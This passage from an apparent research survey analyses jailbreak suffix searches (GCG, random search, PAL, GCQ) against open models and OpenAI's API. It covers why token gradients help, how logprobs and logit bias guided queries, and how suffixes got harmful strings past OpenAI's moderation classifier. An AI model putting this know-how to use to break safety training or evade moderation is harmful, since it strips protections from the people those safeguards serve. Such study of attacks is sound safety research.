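A difference in budget doesn't explain it either. With 15 suffix tokens and 10 target tokens, the number of evaluations that the benchmark allows on a 7-billion-parameter model is about

$$\frac{10^{17}}{2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 25} \approx 290{,}000.$$

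Chat-formatting tokens lower this count somewhat, but it is still close to the 250,000 evaluations in the RAILS ablation. Gemma-2-2B is a further check because it is smaller, so the same compute budget allows about three times as many evaluations. RAILS still did worse than uniform guessing on this model, while GCG reached 1.78.

Suffix length could matter more. Nurlanov and colleagues used 20 tokens in the ablation, and longer suffixes worked even better on Llama 2. Ten random tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary contain about 150 bits of information, and a 15-token suffix can hold at most 225. A 20-token suffix could hold 300, which would double the spare capacity. The usual target string for a harmful request needs far less information from the suffix, because it mostly restates the request in the prompt. The benchmark used only 15-token suffixes for random targets, so it can't separate the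 effect of suffix length from the effect of the target.

A third possibility is that a jailbreak needs only a modest fall in loss. If the model always picks its most likely token, it produces the whole target whenever each target token has a probability above one half, even though the average loss may be as high as 0.69. Lowering the loss from 0.6 to 0.01 would then make the search look much better without changing the opening of the response. With an average loss of 4.2 per token on random targets, GCG would rarely make Llama 2 produce all ten tokens, and RAILS, at 11.1, would almost never do so. If the benchmark counted only complete targets, the two searches might look tied on random targets too.

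There is good evidence that jailbreaks don't require the lowest loss. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) tested every candidate that GCG had evaluated for 30 harmful requests, instead of only the one with the lowest loss. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the share of requests with a successful suffix from 20% to 77%. For each of those requests, an average of 12,321 suffixes worked, or about 5% of the 256,000 candidates in a full run. On Vicuna-7B, the average was 46,205, or about 36% of the candidates. A response counted as a success only if it contained no refusal phrase and a classifier judged it harmful. With so many attempts per request, some successes may be judging errors, but errors alone are unlikely to account for thousands of them per request.

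Liao and Sun also plotted the candidates' losses for one request. Suffixes with lower losses were more likely to work, but many with higher losses worked too. Some low-loss suffixes failed because the loss on the first token was still high, so the model opened with a refusal. *Don't Say No* (2024) likewise reports that in a 500-step run of GCG, the suffixes with the lowest loss did not have the highest ASR.

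These results help explain the near-tie. Much of a better optimizer's advantage can go into lowering a loss that is already low enough, or into fitting later tokens that the model never reaches. However, both papers studied suffixes that GCG found. They don't show how low a loss random search reaches on the same requests, and the RAILS ablation compares only success rates.

The target itself may also make useful changes easier to find. "Sure, here is" is a common way to begin a response, so many different suffixes might make it somewhat more likely, while far fewer may help with a given random string. Random search would then work well for the common opening but badly for the random string, where a gradient could still point to some of the rare useful tokens. The 2024 trojan competition fits this account, since random search was far too slow there until the winning team narrowed the vocabulary.

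Rando and Vaiter tested a case between the two tasks. Their random search had a natural-language target but no harmful request in the prompt, and it still brought the loss close to zero. Its 100,000 evaluations took roughly $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, not much more than the benchmark's budget. Random search can therefore optimize a full target string very well without a request or a template, if the target is ordinary language and the search has enough tokens to work with.

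That proviso limits what we can conclude from the result. Rando and Vaiter optimized 100 tokens, nearly seven times as many as in the benchmark, and they describe their task as harder than an ordinary suffix attack because it needed longer strings and more evaluations. Their search also changed one token at a time, while PRS replaces several together. The natural target, the extra length and the smaller changes could all have helped. Separating their effects would require running GCG and random search on the same model with the same suffix length, changing the target in stages from random tokens to ordinary sentences to "Sure, here is", and reporting both loss and success rate.

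## Theory and measurements of how well token gradients predict loss

GCG beat random search by a wide margin on random target strings but had no detectable lead on harmful requests. How much the token gradient helps a search depends on how accurately it predicts a swap's effect on the loss and how often a random swap would help.

### The first-order approximation

A language model begins by converting each token to an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a point in a space with many dimensions. Suppose an attacker wants to replace token $u$ with token $v$ at one position in the suffix. Let $e_u$ and $e_v$ be their embeddings, and let $q$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, computed at $e_u$. GCG relies on the prediction

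$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) - \mathcal{L}(e_u) \approx q^\top (e_v - e_u).$$

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives GCG's token ranking from this formula. By the chain rule, the token gradient's entry for $v$ is $g_v = q^\top e_v$, so the formula's right-hand side equals $g_v - g_u$, the HotFlip estimate.

The formula treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate in every direction. That works for tiny changes, but a swap jumps the whole distance from one embedding to another. Writing $\Delta = e_v - e_u$ for the jump, the exact change is

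$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) - \mathcal{L}(e_u) = q^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at some point between the two embeddings. The approximation drops the last term, which grows roughly with the square of the distance.

As an invented example, let $s$ run from 0 at token $u$ to 1 at token $v$, and let the loss along the way be $3 - 2s + 2.5s^2$. The slope at $u$ is −2, so the approximation predicts that the swap will lower the loss from 3 to 1. The loss falls to 2.6 at $s = 0.4$ but then climbs to 3.5 at $s = 1$, so the swap raises the loss even though the gradient at $u$ is correct. An attacker can't stop at $s = 0.4$, where the loss is lower, because no token lies at that point.

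Xu and colleagues assume that the curvature has an upper limit $M$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the jump and the direction of steepest descent, then

$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) - \mathcal{L}(e_u) \le -\|q\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta + \frac{M}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

This guarantees an improvement only when $\|\Delta\| < 2\|q\|\cos\theta / M$. An attack on an image can meet that condition by taking a smaller step, but an attack on text may be unable to, because its shortest step is the distance to the nearest other token.

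GCG can tolerate large errors in the gradient's loss predictions because it uses them only to shortlist tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, point out that with perfect predictions, a search could take the top-ranked token. GCG's need to evaluate 512 candidates per step is a sign that the predictions are rough.

### When a search needs a gradient

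If a fraction $p$ of all possible swaps lowers the loss, a batch of $B$ random swaps contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^B.$$

| Share of swaps that help | $B = 5$ | $B = 20$ | $B = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 5.0% |

If 1% of token swaps lower the loss, a random batch of GCG's size almost always contains one of them, so a gradient can hardly raise the chance of making progress. But if only 0.01% do, 19 out of 20 random batches contain none.

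Even a very inaccurate gradient is valuable when few swaps help. On Llama 2, GCG's shortlists keep 5,120 of the roughly 640,000 possible swaps. If 0.01% of all swaps help, that is 64 swaps. Suppose the shortlists include just six of them. A batch of 512 candidates from the shortlists then has a 45% chance of containing a useful swap, nine times the chance for a batch drawn at random from all possible swaps.

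PRS tests one candidate at a time, so if a fraction $p$ of swaps help, it needs $1/p$ proposals on average to find an improvement. That is 100 proposals when $p$ is 1% and 10,000 proposals, a full run, when $p$ is 0.01%.

One limitation of the argument is that it counts any improvement, however small. The formula also works if $p$ includes only swaps that lower the loss by some minimum amount, and large improvements are rarer than small ones. A gradient can therefore speed up a search by finding swaps that lower the loss more, even where random swaps often help a little.

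### Gradient ranks of useful swaps

*ADAPT* contains the most direct test of the ranking, although its searches were for prompts that activate features inside a model (Gemma 2 2B), with the negative of the activation as the loss. For each of 50 features, the researchers went back through the steps of the GCG runs that had ended with the highest and lowest activations. They generated 64 new candidates in GCG's usual way, drawing from the 1,024 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, and recorded the gradient rank of each candidate that increased the activation.

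These successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks of the shortlist. The top-ranked tokens still contributed a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so they tended to help more when they helped.

This near-chance result applies only within the shortlist, whose candidates all came from the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary. When the researchers also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the tokens that the gradient favored produced more of the improvements. The gradient thus seems able to separate promising regions of the vocabulary from unpromising ones but not to rank a few hundred promising tokens. GCG needs only the first ability, because it samples uniformly from the shortlist.

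In a third test, the researchers sampled candidates from the model's own next-token predictions, much as BEAST does. Many of the successful swaps were near the top of the gradient's ranking, but another cluster was at the very bottom and consisted mostly of punctuation and formatting tokens. Nurlanov and colleagues found that formatting marks were also among the most common fragments in the suffixes from RAILS. Nobody has tested whether the gradient has the same bias against these tokens on jailbreaks, but if it does, random search can try useful tokens that GCG's shortlists tend to leave out, which could offset some of the gradient's advantage.

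GCG and BEAST were also close overall in *ADAPT*, where GCG found a stronger activation for 56.4% of 486 features. GCG did better on features in the model's early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Each often succeeded where the other failed. A method that started with beam search and then mixed gradient-guided swaps with sampled ones beat GCG on 70.4% of features.

Some of GCG's failures in these tests had little to do with the accuracy of the gradient. When the researchers ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation in a reference dataset. Random choices early in a run can lead GCG into a local minimum, where no single swap helps, so even a perfect ranking of single swaps would not get it out.

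### Position and distance

GCG also leaves some of the gradient's information unused. It picks the position to change at random and ignores the $g_u$ term of its prediction. This term doesn't affect the ranking of tokens at a given position, but it differs between positions. A large positive $g_u$ means that moving away from the current token should lower the loss, so that position is a promising one to change.

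Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG for 1,000 iterations and found that $g_u$ was usually positive at the position each winning candidate had changed. They present this as a weakness of GCG, since the algorithm spends many evaluations on positions with negative values. It is also evidence that the gradient is informative, because the first-order formula predicts this pattern. The evidence would be weaker if most suffix tokens had positive values to begin with.

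Their attack, MAGIC, changes only positions where $g_u$ is positive. If $j$ positions qualify, each candidate replaces about $\sqrt{j}$ tokens at once. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B, MAGIC reached an ASR of 74% in an average of 334 iterations, compared with 54% and 510 iterations for GCG. Most of the gain in ASR probably came from changing several tokens at once, because I-GCG also does this without the sign rule and reached 72% in the same test, one request fewer. I-GCG needed 418 iterations on average, so the sign of the gradient may have helped mainly with speed.

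Xu and colleagues identify a problem with how GCG compares replacements at a single position. The predicted improvement is $\|q\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$, so a token can score well because it lies in the right direction or simply because it is far from the current token. The prediction also becomes less reliable as that distance grows. The table compares two invented tokens, with $\|q\| = 1$ and $M = 0.4$.

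| Token | Distance | $\cos\theta$ | Predicted change in loss | Largest possible curvature error | Worst-case change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.60 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.56 | +0.13 | −0.43 |

GCG ranks A above B, even though A could raise the loss and B is certain to lower it. Xu and colleagues instead shortlist the 256 tokens with the highest $\cos\theta$, then give those with larger predicted improvements a better chance of selection.

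In the ablation on Llama-2-7B, the new shortlists raised ASR from 55% to 65% and cut average iterations from 702 to 620. Keeping GCG's ordinary shortlists but favoring their top-ranked tokens left ASR at 55%. That fits the near-uniform ranks in *ADAPT*, where a token's place in the shortlist did little to predict whether it would help. All the rates in the ablation are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 requests. If so, the gain from the new shortlists amounts to two requests.

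Changing the objective had a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues dropped the part of the target string that made the model admit to being harmful and added a penalty for likely refusals. With these changes, the attack succeeded on every request after an average of 261 iterations.

### Better and worse gradients

Another way to find out how much the gradient matters is to change its quality and leave the rest of GCG alone. Li, Guo and colleagues did this by altering how the gradient passes back through the model. Each block of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes an update and adds it to the block's input:

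$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m).$$

The gradient therefore has two parts, one that passes directly through $z_m$ and one that passes through the update $R_m$. The researchers measured both parts during GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B and found that they pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks, partly canceling each other.

To see which route matters more for real swaps, the researchers changed a random token in the prompt and recorded the values on both routes. They then reran the original prompt, substituting the recorded values on one route at a time. The loss changed far more when they did this on the direct route. This suggested giving that route more weight in the gradient, which their method LSGM does by halving the part that comes through the updates. A second method, LILA, replaces the gradient at one token's internal state in a middle layer with a direction based on how that state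 has changed since the search began.

The table shows results for 100 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

| Version of GCG | Responses that matched the whole target string (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 candidates from the top 256 tokens | 60 | 44 |
| 20 candidates from the top 4 tokens | 54 | 38 |
| 20 candidates, with LSGM | 72 | 62 |
| 20 candidates, with LSGM and LILA | 87 | 68 |
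| 20 candidates, with the direct route weakened instead | 0 | 0 |

The last row is strong evidence that GCG depends on its gradient, at least when it evaluates few candidates. Weakening the direct route made the gradient favor the wrong tokens, and exact evaluation could not make up for this because the shortlist of four tokens contained no good options.

LSGM deliberately distorts the gradient, and this made the attack much better. The ordinary gradient is the exact derivative of the loss, but it describes only tiny changes to an embedding. The attacker has to swap whole tokens, which changes the embedding by a large amount, and a distorted gradient can predict the effect of these swaps better.

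In the same work, Li, Guo and colleagues also changed suffix tokens at random and compared the resulting losses with linear predictions from the gradient at each layer. The correlation was above 0.8 in every layer after the 14th, but very weak for the internal states at the suffix tokens in the middle of the model. So a linear prediction works well once the effect of a swap has reached the later layers and the positions near the response, and most of the error seems to arise before then.

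To save time, Ciosek and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with a less accurate estimate. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state at layer 18, so GCG could skip the backward pass. The attack still chose among its candidates by exact loss. GCG's success rates are low in these tests because it ran for only 25 steps with a 10-token suffix.

| Model | Exact gradient, HarmBench (%) | Predicted gradient, HarmBench (%) | Exact gradient, JailbreakBench (%) | Predicted gradient, JailbreakBench (%) |
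|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.9 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The predicted gradient did about as well as the exact one in every comparison. The researchers don't report how closely the two agreed in these runs. In a separate experiment that perturbed embeddings directly, the predicted gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 to 0.43 with the exact one, and its entries had the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the agreement was similar for GCG, then GCG worked about as well with a rough approximation of the gradient as with the exact one.

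That result could mean that GCG needs only a rough idea of which tokens are promising, since it checks every candidate afterward, or that it needs no gradient at all on these requests and random candidates would have done equally well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Its random baseline was a single random suffix with no search, which succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama-2-7B. As Ciosek and colleagues note, this is different from running GCG with random proposals.

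The predicted gradient also made the attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast. This speedup is surprisingly large, because with 512 candidates per step, computing the gradient takes under 1% of the operations. The attack may have used fewer candidates per step, or the backward pass may have been slow for reasons other than the number of operations, such as memory use.

### Continuous suffixes

If token gradients were themselves faulty, an attack that followed them in small steps would fail too. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, allows a comparison with discrete search. Akar wanted to make a model answer English questions in German. He first added a "German" direction to the model's internal activations, then searched for a suffix that reproduced the resulting activations. One version used GCG's discrete search with 20 tokens, 512 candidates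 and 250 steps. The other replaced the tokens with 20 freely adjustable embeddings and optimized them by ordinary gradient descent for 150 steps.

The table gives the percentage of 30 questions that the model answered in German, for two strengths of the added direction.

| Model | Continuous, strength 1 | Discrete, strength 1 | Continuous, strength 2 | Discrete, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
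| Gemma-2-2B | 97 | 53 | 93 | 87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93 | 80 | 70 | 97 |

At strength 1, the continuous suffix did far better on Gemma and somewhat better on Qwen. Akar reports that continuous suffixes reached lower losses than any discrete one. The exception in the table, Qwen at strength 2, came from empty responses, so matching the target activations too closely can evidently give worse results than matching them roughly. Akar suggests that the continuous suffix pushed the activations to such extreme values that the model could no longer produce text.

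These results indicate that discretization is mostly to blame. The continuous search used the gradient of the same loss in the same models, and it worked when it could take small steps. When Akar converted each optimized embedding to the nearest token, the German responses disappeared. The same problem probably explains why PEZ, which also rounds continuous representations to tokens, did badly in Zou and colleagues' original comparison.

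A gap between continuous and discrete suffixes can have two causes. The discrete search may have missed good token sequences, or no 20-token sequence may have matched the target as well as arbitrary embeddings could. A better gradient would help only in the first case. The sample is also small, and most runs used a single random seed. Running the discrete search with higher numerical precision raised its success rate on Gemma at strength 1 from 53% to 70%, which Akar considers within the normal variation between seeds. The gap on Gemma would remain after a change of that size, but the gap on Qwen might not. Answering in German is also a much easier request than those that safety training targets.

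### The masked-gradient inference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) showed that some defenses for image classifiers only mask the gradients and leave the classifier easy to fool. Its attacks broke seven of nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the usual test for this problem. A defense probably masks its gradients if black-box attacks, which don't have access to gradients, succeed on it while white-box attacks, which do, fail.

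If an attack on an image model follows the gradient and does worse than one that never computes it, the gradient must be misleading. An attacker with white-box access has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more. Because pixels can change by tiny amounts, an accurate gradient always gives a good next step.

The rule doesn't hold for language models, because ordinary curvature can make a correct gradient a poor guide to the effect of a token swap even when no defense masks the gradient. The success of PRS on models where GCG does badly therefore doesn't imply masked gradients. Li, Guo and colleagues liken using the token gradient to attacking one image classifier with gradients from another, where the gradient is accurate but belongs to a slightly different problem.

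GCG's design weakens the inference further. An image attack moves in the direction of the gradient, so a bad gradient ruins it, whereas GCG uses the gradient only to choose its shortlists of token swaps. If the gradient were pure noise, the shortlists would be a random 0.8% of all swaps. If 1% of all swaps lower the loss, about 51 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps would lower it, and a batch of 512 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. GCG would then behave like random search and might succeed. It would do clearly worse than random search only if the gradient systematically kept useful tokens off the shortlists, as happened when Li, Guo and colleagues weakened the direct route. So GCG might succeed even with a bad gradient, and its failure doesn't prove that the gradient is masked.

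Templates can also create a false sign of gradient masking. Nearly all of PRS's success against R2D2 came from a new template, although R2D2 looks like a clear case of masking.

A fair test for masking in text would run the same search twice, once with shortlists from the gradient and once with random shortlists of the same size. If the gradient were masked, the random version would clearly win. The RAILS ablation comes close to this design, and its near-tie shows no sign of masking on Llama-2-7B. The results on random targets also suggest that masking isn't widespread, since GCG could not have led on all five models if their gradients were broadly misleading. Those results don't rule out masking that affects only harmful requests, but the RAILS ablation did use harmful requests.

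### Useless, weak or unnecessary

The success of random search could mean that token gradients are useless, that they are weak but still useful, or that some targets are too easy to require them. Two results are strong evidence against the first explanation. Random search fell far behind gradient-based search on random targets, and GCG's success rate fell to zero when Li, Guo and colleagues weakened the more informative part of its gradient.

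Nearly all of the measurements are consistent with the token gradient being a weak but useful predictor of loss. It finds promising parts of the vocabulary but ranks the tokens within them poorly. GCG makes up for this by evaluating many candidates, which also explains why it worked as well with a predicted gradient. LSGM raised ASR by 24 percentage points without adding evaluations, so there was room to improve the gradient.

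The claim that gradients are unnecessary for easy targets is about the task and the budget. By the batch formula, the same weak signal can help a great deal when useful swaps are rare and hardly at all when they are common. If that explains the different results on the two kinds of target, $p$ should be much higher for "Sure, here is" than for random strings. Researchers could check this by measuring $p$ directly, which requires only forward passes on a large random sample of swaps at several stages of a search.

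A large number of evaluations can hide the gradient's contribution. The budget in the RAILS ablation was large enough for random search to make up for many wasted proposals. Li, Guo and colleagues cut GCG's candidates per step by 96%, and its ASR on Llama-2-7B fell only from 44% to 38%. They didn't run random search on the same small budget. If random search's ASR fell much further than GCG's, the gradient would be useful on harmful requests too, by saving evaluations. Rando and Vaiter's search, which tried only five random tokens at a time, suggests that random search's ASR might not fall much, although their search optimized 100 tokens and had far more room to improve.

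## Experiments on commercial APIs that return log-probabilities

Attackers usually can't get gradients from a commercial model, but in early 2024 OpenAI's API returned enough log-probabilities to guide a search. Three research teams used them to attack GPT models. One of the attacks, PRS, succeeded on 28% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo with its template alone and on 96% with search and self-transfer. These results are out of date because they concern models from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI has since changed a setting that two of the three attacks needed.

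### What a short list of logprobs gives an attacker

For each token the model generated, OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of only the most likely choices at that position, at first the top five and later the top 20.

A short list can be enough for random search, which only has to know whether a change made the target token more likely. If the list has $k$ entries and the target token is missing, at least $k$ other tokens are as likely as the target, so its probability $p$ satisfies

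$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Any token with a probability above 4.8% therefore always appears in a list of 20, and any token above 16.7% always appears in a list of five. Much less likely tokens often appear too, because a chat model tends to put nearly all its probability on a few openings. If a refusal has a probability of 99%, "Sure" can appear in the top 20 with a small fraction of 1%.

PRS suits this kind of access well because it scores only the first target token, which takes one query that generates one token. When "Sure" is not among the tokens returned with log-probabilities, all suffixes score equally badly and the search has nothing to guide it. A good template can bring "Sure" into the returned list before the search begins.

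Scoring a longer target string takes more queries. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for tokens in the prompt as well, so an attacker could append the target string to the prompt and score all of it at once. OpenAI removed this option around September 2023, and attackers then had to work through the target one token at a time. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, estimate that a simple version takes two queries per target token. With 18-token targets and 32 candidates per step, a budget of 25,000 queries would last for

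$$\frac{25{,}000}{2 \times 18 \times 32} \approx 21 \text{ steps},$$

compared with 500 in a GCG run. Even if one query could score a whole candidate, they put the price of GCG's 256,000 evaluations at $18 per request on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks of early 2024 therefore concentrated on using fewer queries.

### GCG with a proxy model

GCG's selection step needs only the loss, so an attacker with logprobs can run it on a remote model. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) keeps that step but replaces the gradient shortlist with a proxy, a local model that stands in for the target. Its attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), maintains a pool of the 128 best prompts found so far and repeats four steps.

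1. Take the best prompt in the pool and make 8,192 variants, each with one random token changed.
2. Run the proxy on all the variants and keep the 32 with the lowest loss.
3. Query the commercial model for the true loss of those 32.
4. Add each one that beats the worst prompt in the pool, and discard that worst prompt.

This version uses the proxy's loss but not its gradient. The attacker can also stop scoring a variant as soon as its partial loss exceeds that of the worst prompt in the pool, which cut the cost by about 30%.

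Hayase and colleagues used GCQ to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model, output 574 harmful strings word for word. The proxy was Mistral 7B without safety training. With 20-token prompts, the attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole test cost $80. The researchers allowed 256,000 queries per string in their tests on open models, nearly 400 times as many as in this test, so the budget here was roughly 650.

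Much of the success came from the starting prompt. The researchers filled it with copies of the target string, and the model continued the repetition in 161 cases before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, the search solved only two of the first 20 strings. GCQ succeeded on 97.9% of targets of up to 20 tokens but usually failed on targets too long to fit in the prompt, because the model had no full copy to repeat. Doubling the prompt to 40 tokens and the budget to $2 solved all 39 long targets that had failed.

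The experiment shows that a few hundred scored prompts can give an attacker exact control over a completion model's output. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the task was to repeat text rather than answer a request the model would normally refuse.

The attack needed feedback from the target model, at least to produce exact strings. On open models, suffixes optimized only on a proxy never produced the target string when transferred. When the attack used Vicuna-13B as the proxy and also queried the target, Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 38.8% of the time. The rate was 79.1% when Vicuna-7B served as its own proxy, so the quality of the proxy also matters.

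### Searching without a proxy

Hayase and colleagues also built a version that uses no proxy or gradient. It tries one random replacement at every position in the suffix, picks the position where the loss fell most, and then, unlike GCG, tries more random tokens only at that position.

They tested this change on Vicuna-7B with exact target strings. With gradients, the new search needed about half as many loss queries as GCG to reach the same success rate. Without gradients, it still beat ordinary GCG by about 30%, so the better choice of position more than made up for losing the gradient. If both figures refer to queries, removing the gradient from the improved search raised the number of queries by roughly half.

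The same approach worked on classifiers that return scores. OpenAI's moderation API rates text for several kinds of harmful content, and the researchers searched for suffixes that lowered the sum of its scores. They optimized one 20-token suffix on 20 harmful strings and appended it to 554 others. After 2,000 API requests, 99.2% of those 554 strings passed without a flag. A 5-token suffix reached 94.8% after 40,000 requests. About 34% of the full set passed without any suffix, so the suffixes account for much, but not all, of these pass rates. The search needed few requests because each could hold 32 texts.

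### PAL and its random-search version

PAL, an attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, is designed to elicit actual answers to harmful requests. At each step, it uses the gradient of a proxy model, Vicuna-7B, to generate 128 candidate suffixes and the proxy's loss to narrow them to 32. It then queries the target model with these candidates and keeps the best one. The attacker can also fine-tune the proxy on the target model's responses to make the two models more alike. To save queries, PAL stops scoring a candidate once the target model's output departs from the target string, a rule similar to RAILS's auto-regressive loss.

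The researchers allowed up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 AdvBench requests. Two of them read the responses and counted an attack as successful if at least one response was clearly harmful and useful to the attacker. The table gives ASR in percent for PAL, for TAP, in which one language model writes and refines prompts for another, and for RAL, which replaces PAL's proxy with random proposals.

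| Model | TAP | RAL | PAL | PAL with a fine-tuned proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 80 | – | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 58 | – | 70 | 74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 26 | 48 | 42 |

PAL's best result on the June version beats TAP by only two requests, and the TAP figure comes from another paper with a slightly different rule for success. PAL's eight-request lead on the November version is more convincing. PAL also cost about half as much there, at $0.88 per success against $1.68. Fine-tuning the proxy made little difference on any of the models.

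Only 6 of the 37 successful attacks on the November version produced the target string word for word. In others, the model opened with a variation such as "Sure thing!" or went straight to the content. The loss therefore guided the search to harmful answers even when they didn't contain the exact target string, another sign that jailbreaks don't require a very low token-forcing loss.

The same work includes an unusually direct test of gradients on harmful requests. GCG++, the team's improved version of GCG, uses a different loss and handles Llama 2's response format more carefully. After 1,000 steps on Llama-2-7B, it produced the exact target string for 94% of requests. A version with random proposals instead of gradients reached 78%, still well above ordinary GCG's 56%. The random version used the standard token-forcing loss instead of GCG++'s, so the gradient may not account for all of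 the 16-point gap. A small formatting correction, letting the response begin with a space, by itself raised GCG from 56% to 76% after 500 steps.

Gradient guidance helped more when queries were scarce. With 25,000 queries, RAL produced the exact target string for 10% of requests to Llama-2-7B and PAL for 38%, even though PAL's gradients came from a different model. This fits the batch formula. An attacker who pays for every query benefits more from gradients than an attacker with a local model, but can get them only from a proxy model.

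### The logit-bias change

The API returned logprobs for only the top five tokens at a time, but GCQ and PAL both needed logprobs for other tokens. They obtained them through logit bias, an API setting that adds a chosen constant to a token's score before the model computes its probabilities. Developers use this setting to keep a response in a fixed format, for example. At the time, the bias also changed the returned logprobs, so an attacker could push any token into the top five, read its altered logprob and calculate the original by correcting for the known bias.

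Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used logit bias and logprobs together to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Google, and one of the defenses they proposed was to reject any query that uses both. The two companies changed their APIs in response to this model theft, and the effect on jailbreaks was a side benefit.

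Hayase and colleagues date OpenAI's change to March 2024, after which logit bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in the list. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that this made GCQ and PAL ineffective. Hayase and colleagues are more cautious, noting that in May 2024 an attacker could still infer hidden logprobs from the model's choice of token, at a much higher cost.

The model-stealing tests suggest that an attack without logprobs would take 15 to 40 times as many queries. To reconstruct a model's full list of token scores, the best method took a quarter of a query per score when it could combine logit bias with the top five logprobs. Methods that used logit bias without logprobs took 3.7 to 10 queries per score. At those ratios, a 10-cent GCQ attack would cost $1.50 to $4. That increase would seriously hinder testing thousands of suffixes on many requests, but it would not stop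 a determined attacker from running one attack.

### PRS on GPT models

PRS still worked after OpenAI's change because its template could bring "Sure" into the top 20 tokens without logit bias. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on 50 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are ASR in percent.

| Model | Default template alone | Custom template alone | Best result with random search |
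|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 72 | 100 |

The template alone succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model on which the researchers had developed it, so the results for this model provide no evidence about the search.

On GPT-4 Turbo, search and self-transfer added 34 successes to the template's 14. This is the best evidence from these tests that returned logprobs helped an attacker. Some of the gain may come from trying many suffixes, since a prompt that fails once may succeed with a small change. A control that tried the same number of random suffixes and ignored the logprobs would measure that part.

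On GPT-4o, rewriting the template accounted for 36 of the 50 successes and random search for the other 14. Without logprobs, the attacker could not have run the search but would still have had a 72% success rate.

### Noise in the returned logprobs

Random search assumes that the same suffix always gets the same score, which was not true of OpenAI's API. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent one query 1,000 times and got varying log-probabilities. They had set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens, and fixed the seed, which should make any remaining random choices repeatable. This variation can make a search reject a better suffix or accept a worse one.

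Hayase and colleagues measured the same effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They computed the loss for one prompt and one eight-token target 1,000 times, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.068. They could not identify the cause but ruled out error in their own calculation, which was accurate to at least three decimal places.

How much this matters depends on the size of the improvements. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a new suffix lowers the true loss by $\delta$. If the attacker scores the old and new suffixes once each, the chance that the better one looks worse is

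$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.068$, this gives the following error rates.

| True fall in loss | Chance of rejecting the better suffix |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.30 | 0.1% |

Noise in the log-probabilities doesn't hide large improvements, but a search that progresses through many small ones will miss a good share of them. Averaging $n$ readings divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$ but multiplies the number of queries by $n$.

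Keeping the best score makes the problem worse. If a search tries 100 changes that have no real effect, the luckiest reading will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than its true value, or 0.17 in this case. A later suffix that truly lowers the loss by 0.10 would then beat that score only about 15% of the time. An attacker can avoid this by periodically rescoring the current suffix instead of relying on its old score.

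Noise had little effect on GCQ because the best and worst prompts in its pool usually differed by at least 3 in loss, so Hayase and colleagues took no steps against it. When they retried their successful prompts, about 90% produced the target string again. Noise also did not prevent PRS from reaching 96% on GPT-4 Turbo, so although it hindered attackers, it was a weak defense.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

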